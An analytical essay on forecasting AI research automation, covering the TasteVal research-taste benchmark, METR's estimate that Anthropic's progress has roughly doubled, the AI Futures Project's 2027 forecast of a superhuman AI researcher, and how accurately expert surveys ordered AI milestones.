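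A SAR has to match the best researcher at a leading company, and the experts in the baseline may not be that good. An average of three people attempted each task. If they were typical company researchers, the best of three would be about 0.85 standard deviations above the median, or 1.4 times as good in Lifland's original settings. An AI with 2.3 times that person's taste would score 3.3, not far below the 3.7 of the best researcher in a thousand. The 95% interval would run from 1.6 to 6.2, and the best of three attempts is also partly due to luck. Even so, AI may be close to the SAR standard at designing small experiments, while in November OpenAI's agents were still failing at most complex coding tasks for inference. AI has probably reached part of the later milestone before completing the earlier one.

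### Why final results show no break

Claude Opus 5.5's final results are only 14% better than the experts'. This measure has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8). Its pace did not change significantly in December 2025, although it comes from the same attempts as the compute multiplier.

Diminishing returns would explain much of the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experts reach a score of 0.64 after 10 hours, 0.80 after 16 and 1.00 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.64 has a compute multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. The next two models finish at 0.80 and 1.00, so their multipliers are 0.4 and 1. Each model's result is 25% better than the last, but the multiplier grows 1.6-fold and then 2.5-fold, because the experts took much longer to make the last improvement. At the measured rate for final results, each step would take almost five months. The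 multiplier would therefore double every seven months at first and then in less than four, even though the models' results kept improving at the same rate.

The measured scores follow a similar pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, final results tripled and the compute multiplier grew ninefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, final results improved by only 63%, yet the multiplier grew eightfold. Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated everything as if each attempt had stopped early, when scores are usually still climbing quickly. This brought the two trends closer together. Final results doubled every 10.5 months at a five-hour limit, and the multiplier's recent growth slowed.

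The break may therefore be largely due to where the models now are on the experts' curve, and not to a sudden change in AI in December 2025. The data aren't enough to tell. A steady trend would produce an apparent break in final results at least as large as the observed one about 12% of the time, and the likeliest date for that break is also December 2025. Newer models also make better use of long attempts. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the 30th hour, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

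The compute multiplier is still the more relevant number for forecasting research speed, because an AI that halves a company's experiment time is valuable even if the final product is only slightly better. But the multiplier's doubling time depends on how quickly returns diminish over 40 hours on these eight tasks. Returns on company research could diminish more slowly or more quickly, and nobody has measured the rate.

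### Designing experiments and choosing questions

TasteVal's tasks have a clear problem and a score that the researcher can check after each experiment. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores. At the recent doubling time, halving the multiplier sets AI back about three months. That effect is small compared with Greenblatt's 20-fold gap between kinds of software task, but these tasks are fairly tidy even without a score.

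Models are further behind on other parts of taste. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Models are also improving slowly at predicting an experiment's score before it runs. They have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by chance variation, and on the current trend would close 90% of it around October 2030. This skill matters for the compute multiplier too, because a researcher who can predict a result can skip the experiment.

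Jaffe and Sherburn found that none of the models' 540 final submissions contained a structural component that did not already exist in the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of them combined known methods. On tasks of this length, a lack of invention in this strict sense therefore doesn't distinguish models from people, though it may over a year-long research program.

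In the AI Futures Model, taste includes choosing which problem to work on, but TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test that choice. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested both choosing a question and designing a study in political science, with an evaluation they call SnyderBench. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of American politics, each with an important question and a design that could answer it. As examples of good work, they gave the models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who had been Hall's adviser. Human and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which.

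Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the models released from January 2026 onward beat him on design, having learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history substitutes for a controlled trial. Even the newer models mostly lost to him on the value of the question. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, which probably makes their designs easier to beat than their questions, since methods have advanced and the value of his most-cited questions has had time to become clear.

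Hall and Myers also found that the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, and they suggest that there may be no stable standard for an AI to meet. But the models lost most of the comparisons, and they would have won about half if the graders had been guessing. This implies that the graders, or at least the AI ones, shared some preference, though that preference may not track the value of the research.

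There is a similar difficulty in AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would get 77%. These were fairly clear cases, because the benchmark kept only judgments that researchers felt strongly about after discussing their disagreements. However, the score measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

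So there is fairly good evidence that AI has overtaken people at designing experiments on a given problem, but weak evidence that it has not at choosing problems. The AI Futures Model represents taste as a single number, so strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. In its terms, an AI 4.6 times as good as the median researcher at designing experiments and 0.8 times as good at choosing problems would have an overall taste of about 3.7, enough for a SAR. But a company with that AI would still benefit from keeping the people who choose its problems, and a SAR is supposed to make all human researchers unnecessary. Under that stricter reading, a SAR can't arrive until coding is automated and AI is good enough at every part of taste.

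### How forecasters used the early results

The AI Futures Project had TasteVal's early results two months before publication. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a forecast from August 16, reported that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on the benchmark's checkable tasks. Lifland raised his median for the slope of taste from 2.1 to 2.3, and his median for the best researcher's advantage over the typical one from 3.7 to 4. The results also influenced Halstead, who was setting his parameters for the first time and chose 2.69 and 4.35. Kokotajlo left his at 3 and 4 because his slope was already the highest.

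These changes are small compared with what TasteVal measured. Jaffe and Sherburn found that since December 2025 the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They calculated that Kokotajlo's parameters imply a doubling about every 8 points. The other figures in the last column are approximate because they scale that 8-point estimate to each forecaster's parameters.

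| | Slope | Best researcher against median | ECI points per doubling of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 10 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8 |
| Kokotajlo, unchanged | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| TasteVal since December 2025 | | | 4.6 |

A steeper slope directly shortens the climb to the SAR. If taste starts at the same level, Lifland's change shortens the climb by 9%, measured in the logarithm of effective compute. A cautious response was reasonable given how narrow the tasks are. The evidence is also less independent than an outside test would be, because all three forecasters supported the design of TasteVal, which defines taste much as their model does.

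Jaffe and Sherburn put their full rate into Kokotajlo's version of the model. The chance of a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for artificial superintelligence became about 19 months earlier, moving from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the pace since December 2025 continues and that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at designing experiments. The political science results are a reason to doubt the second assumption.

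They also used their rate in an economic model to test whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress. Good research taste helped much less when people still had to do part of the work. In a fully automated laboratory, AI could sustain this acceleration across most of the plausible range for the contribution of better researchers to progress. If people still received a third of research spending, it could do so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

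### Does early taste mean early coding?

Halstead also concluded from the August results that if human-level taste was nearer than the forecasters had thought, human-level coding probably was too.

The model's structure encourages this step, because the forecasters tie taste to the arrival of the AC. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster expects AI's taste to be one standard deviation above the median researcher's when the AC arrives, and to improve by two standard deviations a year. A test then puts today's AI at half a standard deviation above the median. If the forecaster is right about taste at the AC's arrival, the AC is three months away, and the SAR follows 13 months later, when taste reaches 3.1 standard deviations above the median.

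But the guess could be wrong. If coding still needs two years, AI's taste will by then be 4.5 standard deviations above the median, well past the best researcher's. The gap from AC to SAR then falls from 13 months to zero, and both arrive in two years. In the first case, the same test result brings the AC forward instead.

Direct evidence about coding helps to choose between these. Research taste is a clue to coding ability, but it adds little once coding can be observed directly, and forecasters in August 2026 could already see a lot of AI coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers about twice as fast, whereas in his settings from December median taste corresponded to a tenfold speedup. Taste on TasteVal's tasks had therefore run ahead of coding, as in the second case.

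Halstead's inference is stronger for the parts of coding that nobody measures well. An AC has to handle vague requests, notice when an approach is failing and decide which results to trust, and a researcher choosing experiments needs much the same skills. TasteVal provides some direct evidence about simpler coding, since one AI agent implemented the experiments of all 24 experts. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 both choose and implement the experiments, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it used the separate coding agent. Coding was already good enough on these small single-chip experiments that dividing the work made no clear difference. This is weaker evidence about a company's large codebases, where much of the remaining coding is.

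Better research taste should also bring the AC forward by speeding up research, but this causal effect is separate from the evidence Halstead had in mind. It depends on companies letting AI choose their experiments, which benchmark scores alone don't establish.

The inference seems right in direction, but it should move the AC date only a little and change the gap that follows more. Halstead seems to have given it modest weight. He cited it among several considerations, some pointing toward a later AC, and ended up with a lower chance of an AC by January 2030 than his model gave. His median was January 2029, between Kokotajlo's November 2027 and Lifland's January 2030. One method behind Lifland and colleagues' November forecast of a SAR in 2027 extends the recent rise in taste in a straight line. By the model's definition, that line can date the SAR only if coding is fully automated by then.

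## Faster AI research before full coding automation

The November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rests mainly on evidence that AI had already made research much faster while coding was only partly automated. In *AI 2027*, software progress reaches five times its normal pace only when the superhuman coder arrives, and most of the speedup comes after that. Anthropic's February risk report also tied the danger to full automation. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and objected that its argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and six months later METR had data from inside Anthropic.

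### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

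METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

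When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the combined figure is misleading.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

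Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle how much AI contributed.

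Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August put the speedup below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

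### One jump or a steeper slope

A year of index scores can't easily distinguish faster progress from a single large improvement. In that year Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger line of models than its earlier Opus line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models' scores alone could reflect a one-time jump from Mythos, with no other change in pace. He thinks the scores METR added for unreleased models rule out that explanation.

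*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, replots METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. The new trend in METR's graph is about 29 points a year, up from about 15. A jump of 5 points plus a slope of 24 points a year would produce the same gain in the first year, but only 24 points in the second. That is still a large acceleration, though a forecaster who mistook the jump for part of the slope would overestimate progress in 2027.

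AI progress has sped up before for a more ordinary reason. Epoch AI found that on three of four capability measures, reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The change coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with models using more computation to answer. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes much of that change. Another new training method could have steepened the slope again in late 2025, and METR itself suspects causes other than AI for the speedup in that period.

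### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts.

If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, better software has to supply the whole acceleration in effective compute. Write A for the overall speedup and s for software's share of the old pace. Then

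software speedup = 1 + (A − 1) / s

For a doubling, this gives 2.5 if software supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra starts with this range but widens it to between 2 and 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Better software requires both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Anthropic employees reported a 12-fold uplift in October.

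An uplift of 10 in this sense is much more useful than having ten times the staff, because ten people sharing one person's job would spend much of their time coordinating. Cotra compares the uplift to each researcher doing everything, including thinking and talking, ten times as fast, so that they live through ten days for every day outside.

A 10-fold uplift is also far more than fully automating particular tasks would provide. In August, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If people handed over that share of their work, they could do 1.35 times as much. For a 10-fold uplift, AI would also have to make them more than 7 times as fast at the remaining 74%. So if Cotra's figure is right, most of the speedup comes from helping people with work that AI can't yet do alone, which a forecaster who counts automated tasks would largely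 miss.

Cotra writes that the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if better models and faster research keep reinforcing each other. She also thinks Anthropic has already met its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. That week the company had told investors it "may imminently meet" the definition.

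### Experiment computing and staff reports

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments.

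The effect could be large. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

If computing power for experiments is twice its trend level, software progress is 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. Software supplies about two-thirds of overall progress, so this alone makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, the figure Tadepalli gives.

Under the same formula, Cotra's estimate depends heavily on how fast experiment computing grows. Doubling overall progress takes a 2.5-fold software speedup. If experiment computing stayed on trend, labor would have to rise 5.3-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If experiment computing doubled relative to trend, labor would have to rise 3-fold, and if it grew in step with labor, 2.5-fold.

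In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the extra computing is counted. The result is easy to reproduce. When labor and computing grow in step, labor accounts for 55% of the software speedup, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The distinction matters for forecasts because AI's help can keep growing as models improve, while a company can shift computing toward experiments only until it runs short of it for training and for customers. This is true even though AI arguably deserves credit for the extra computing too, since it made the experiments worth running.

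Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports, which come from informal Slack polls where employees chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its May review, it had already criticized the sample size and framing of an Anthropic survey and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

An uplift can also be measured by what a company would give up to keep it. Tadepalli calculates that a 7-fold uplift, the figure he had used in his explainer, would justify giving up 91% of experiment computing or 98% of researchers. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 91% of the computing cuts software progress to about a third, and making researchers 7 times as fast roughly restores it. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

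OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Those answers imply an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall speedup of about 1.1. The survey may understate the total uplift because it compares the newest AI with an older one rather than with no AI. OpenAI may also be getting less help from AI than Anthropic. But METR was measuring a change since October 2025, so a comparison with GPT-5.2 covers much of the same period. Even a generous correction would leave the estimate far below 10.

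Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose public models have caught up even though its reported research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI help now determined which company leads, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This is weak evidence because, as he acknowledges, DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI provided even a 4-fold uplift. In August, Kokotajlo put the coding uplift at about 2. For Cotra's figure to hold, the uplift at Anthropic must have risen about fivefold in under three months, or it was already well above Kokotajlo's estimate in August. It seems more likely that the true uplift is between the figures from the staff polls and the OpenAI survey, with extra computing power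 for experiments making up part of the difference. AI would then still have sped up research noticeably before anyone fully automated coding. The size of that speedup, and therefore how surprising it was, is much less certain than the 1.9 from the benchmark index.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

On November 10, five days after METR published its figures, Lifland and colleagues converted them into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same result. They placed this speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

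*AI 2027*'s multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder counts only software progress, while the 1.7 is an overall speedup. In Cotra's formula, 1.7 corresponds to a software speedup of between 2 and 2.4, so Anthropic would have had less than half of the speedup expected from the coder. *AI 2027* also assumed that AI would help somewhat before then, so the surprise is in the timing and size of the early help. The full coder could still arrive before the largest speedups.

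A speedup that large was still a surprise, since it had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's settings. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Anthropic, however, had put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in several ways.

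| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the November speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speedup gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for automated work | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model | Sometime in 2027 |
| Labor uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

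The straight-line estimate for taste is July, or September when uncertainty in its inputs is included. Most of the simpler methods don't allow for AI speeding up research further, which should make their dates too late. Davidson's does, but its date holds only if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. The method based on staff reports gives the latest date, even though the reports are probably inflated, because it assumes a constant growth rate. Lifland and colleagues suspect that real growth will be faster.

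The agreement among these six results is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic supplied the data behind most of them and several use the same speedup. If extra computing power for experiments caused a good part of that speedup, those results would all shift to later dates.

### Keeping only the futures that match

Lifland and colleagues got the February date by filtering runs of the AI Futures Model. Each run gives a speedup for November 2026 and a date for an SAR. They kept the model and its input ranges unchanged, discarded the runs that didn't match METR's figure, and took the median SAR date of the rest. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs have a speedup of 1.7 or more by November.

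In the surviving runs, AI also has unusually good research taste. In the median one, it already matches the median researcher's taste in September 2026, which is higher than the simple extrapolation of taste assumes. The surviving runs also allow for further automation. Together, these differences make the filtered date about five months earlier than the earliest straight-line estimate.

Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, and the dates became later, even though that speedup is further evidence that AI was already helping. The surviving runs have to reach 1.7 in November either way, so a higher figure in May means slower growth in between.

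Suppose, with invented numbers, that the part of the speedup above 1 grows at a constant percentage rate, and that an SAR arrives when the speedup reaches 11. A run that rose from 1.1 in May to 1.7 in November multiplied that part by 7 in six months and would reach 11 in July 2027. A run that rose from 1.2 to 1.7 multiplied it by 3.5 and would reach 11 around December 2027. A run that rose from 1.4 to 1.7 would reach 11 in March 2029. Most of the runs that matched only the November figure had evidently grown faster than the run that started from 1.2, and the May condition removed them.

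The estimate based on ECI points also depends heavily on how much AI was helping before anyone measured it properly. The date is December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier and the whole speedup is new. METR found that other factors mattered more in late 2025, which leaves the early part of the curve uncertain and makes the date harder to estimate.

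### Is filtering sound?

Filtering is a standard way to learn from an observation, and it is correct if the model is roughly right and the observation is accurate. A surprising observation makes both conditions more doubtful.

If AI accounts for 80% of the total speedup, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 1.2 to 2.6 for AI's part. A filter that keeps only runs close to 1.7 discards many runs that this range allows. Suppose the August model produced nine runs with a true speedup of 1.3 for every run with 1.7, and METR were half as likely to estimate 1.7 if the true speedup was 1.3 as if it was 1.7. An analyst who allowed for this would give the slower runs 4.5 times the total weight of the faster ones. More than 80% of the weight would then stay on 1.3, and the date would move much less than under the tight filter. Whether METR's error is that large is a matter of judgment, and the hidden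 evidence might justify more confidence than the public range suggests.

The second condition is harder to satisfy. When an event happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, a different model may explain it better. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the August model and 10% confident in an alternative that gave the event a 40% chance. After seeing the event, the forecaster should be 47% confident in the August model and 53% confident in the alternative. If the filtered August model gives an SAR by the end of 2027 a 90% chance and the alternative gives it 30%, the combined chance is 58%. Filtering alone gives 90%, because it keeps only futures that the August model could produce.

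So the February median is a sound estimate of when an SAR would arrive if the August model were right and METR's 1.7 were exact. Lifland and colleagues don't seem to have trusted it much beyond those assumptions. They considered it alongside the simpler methods and concluded only that an SAR would probably arrive sometime in 2027.

They also tried changing the model's inputs and structure to find what had gone wrong. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Their first leading candidate concerns coding just short of the automated coder (AC), where the model does seem vulnerable. Median-level taste adds little to research output in the model, so in a surviving run with taste at that level, most of the speedup must come from coding that is not yet fully automated.

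*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the December model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model, in significant part because the forecasters had deliberately lowered the speedup they expected before then. In August, they also began using coding uplift to forecast when the AC will arrive. Lifland and colleagues estimate how quickly the part of the uplift above 1 doubles, then extrapolate to the level expected of an AC. This method uses direct evidence about partial automation, but the forecast's accuracy depends on the uplift estimates, which range from 1.3 to 12 for late 2026.

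The choice of repair affects the forecast because it changes how much work remains. If partly automated coding speeds up research more than the model assumed, AI may be no closer to an SAR in ability. With three years of work left at the old pace, a steady speedup of 1.7 would bring the SAR in August 2028. If the speedup came early because AI is more capable than the model assumed, less work remains. With eighteen months left at the old pace, the same speedup would bring the SAR in September 2027. Filtering will favor whichever explanation departs less from the original input ranges, whether or not there is evidence for it.

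For that reason, the structure should probably change, at least so that experiment compute has its own measured path and the value of partial coding automation can vary separately from the date of the AC. Until then, a 2027 date deserves less confidence than the filtered runs suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reaches a similar position for other reasons. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

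The model's structure matters even more above the SAR, because it treats the step from an SAR to TED-AI as more AI research. Evidence of faster research therefore automatically moves its TED-AI forecast earlier. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress usually dispute this step. They think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect however good the researchers are. METR's figure of 1.9 measures Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, so it isn't a reason for those people to change their minds about the step from an SAR to TED-AI.

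## How well the order of milestones has been predicted

Nobody can yet check forecasts of whether AI will move quickly from AI research to every other kind of expert work. But for a decade, AI researchers have been predicting when AI will reach less ambitious milestones, and it has now reached many of them.

The largest collection of predictions comes from four surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when particular tasks will become feasible. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

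### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In the first survey round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from winning at poker to proving publishable theorems. Levermore (2023) counted 10 that AI had publicly reached by February 2023, and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9 by then.

The predicted overall pace was therefore about right, but the predicted order could still be wrong. One way to test the order is to compare the milestones two at a time. If AI has reached only one of the two, their order is already clear, even though the other has no date yet. If AI has reached both, the arrival dates give the order. If it has reached neither, the order is not yet known. Dropping the unreached milestones from the test would hide one of the respondents' worst errors, their forecast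 that robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by 2022.

Pairing each of Levermore's 10 reached milestones with each of the 22 unreached ones gives 220 pairs. The respondents' median dates, which are mostly round numbers, are tied in 58 of these. In the other 162, the respondents had the order right in 105 and wrong in 57 (35%). That is better than random ranking, which would get about half wrong, but it is still a high error rate for anyone who wants to treat the list as a fixed sequence.

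Some of the apparent errors may not be real. The median respondent expected an AI to beat the best human players at Angry Birds within about three years, and in 2023 Levermore found no AI that had. The task may have been harder than it looked, or no leading lab may have been interested enough to try. If the labs didn't try, the milestone could have been feasible as the survey defined it, even though Levermore's table lists it as unreached.

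Other errors are too large to explain this way. The median answers in 2016 were a 90% chance of laundry folding within 10 years and only a 10% chance of AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, within 15. For the Putnam to come first, either laundry had to take more than 10 years or the Putnam had to take less than 10. Each had at most a 10% chance, so the chance of the Putnam coming first was at most 20%, however closely the two skills were linked. AI has since reached the Putnam milestone but does not appear to have reached the laundry one.

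Levermore also tested how much the predicted order contributed to the forecasts' accuracy, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The survey respondents got 0.21. Moving all their dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 worsened the score to between 0.24 and 0.29. Keeping the same dates but shuffling them once at random among the milestones worsened it to 0.31. The exact figure means little because it comes from a single shuffle, but the respondents clearly predicted the order better than chance.

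### A dozen milestones from 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and added some harder tasks. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, ranks all 39 tasks by median date. Some tasks, such as writing simple Python code, make poor tests because AI could already do them at the time of the survey. The table lists, in predicted order, a dozen tasks that were still open or nearly so.

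| Task | Predicted median | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments | By 2033 | Reached |
| Do telephone banking as well as human operators | By 2033 | Arguable |
| Fine-tune a language model | By 2033 | Reached |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | By 2033 | Not reached |
| Assemble any LEGO set | By 2033 | Not reached |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | By 2033 | Reached |
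| Find and patch a flaw in popular software | By 2033 | Reached |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 2035 | Arguable |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not reached |
| Research and write a machine learning paper | 2042 | Arguable |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2045 | Arguable |
| Solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | 2050 | Reached |

Five tasks are clearly done and three (laundry, LEGO and house wiring) seem clearly open, which makes 15 pairs of one done task and one open task. The predicted order is wrong in 7 of them. Laundry and LEGO were each predicted to come before the Putnam, the software flaw and the Millennium Prize problem, and house wiring was predicted to come before the Millennium Prize problem.

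Seven wrong pairs out of 15 is about what guessing would produce, but the test is small, and the share of wrong pairs could be anywhere from 28% to 69% depending on how one decides the four arguable cases. If some robot has already folded laundry at a shop employee's speed, the clear cases give 4 wrong pairs out of 12. A dozen tasks with more robotics or less mathematics would also give a different share.

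The theorem milestone is one arguable case, because it requires an AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with them. AI can prove publishable results, but people have usually chosen the famous problems it solved. On a strict reading, AI may have solved a Millennium Prize problem before reaching a milestone that respondents expected to come five years earlier.

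The researchers had also changed their order between rounds. In 2016 laundry was among the first four milestones they expected, but by 2023 it had fallen to 24th of the 39 tasks, behind many language and software tasks. Forecasts of a bestselling novel moved earlier. Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey gave 2049, whereas a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a median of 2034. Respondents seem to have noticed that language was advancing faster than robotics and reordered the list accordingly, though they did not do the same for mathematics.

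### Mathematics and freelance work

According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the December 2024 round of Grace's survey put the median forecast for AI solving a Millennium-type problem at about 2054, four years later than the previous round had. Less than two years after that survey, in September 2026, OpenAI used AI to solve one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

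Other experts did better but were still far off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is an easier milestone than solving one without human input. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

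Meanwhile AI still fails at much ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice as much as the next-best models in its comparison. (The best agent had managed 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025, so this skill is improving quickly as well.)

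Grace's surveys don't cover freelance projects in general. The closest tasks are telephone banking and building the payment website, which respondents in 2023 expected AI to do at least 17 years before solving a Millennium Prize problem. In 2016 the median forecast for telephone banking was 2024. AI researchers evidently expected AI to do much routine office and software work long before great mathematics. AI can build the website, but it would disappoint the client on most randomly chosen freelance jobs.

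The contrast comes partly from how each milestone defines success. An AI can meet the mathematics milestone by solving any one problem from a list of famous ones, even if it fails on all the others. A high score on the Remote Labor Index requires success on most projects, including the awkward ones. If completing any one project to a professional standard were enough, AI would have passed in 2025. A fairer comparison would use the share of all open mathematical problems that AI can solve, but nobody has measured that.

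Even so, the survey respondents who dated the Millennium milestone to 2050 saw the same wording and knew that one success would be enough, so they did make an error. But that error isn't evidence that AI is better at mathematics in general than at freelance work in general.

### A whole that arrives before its parts

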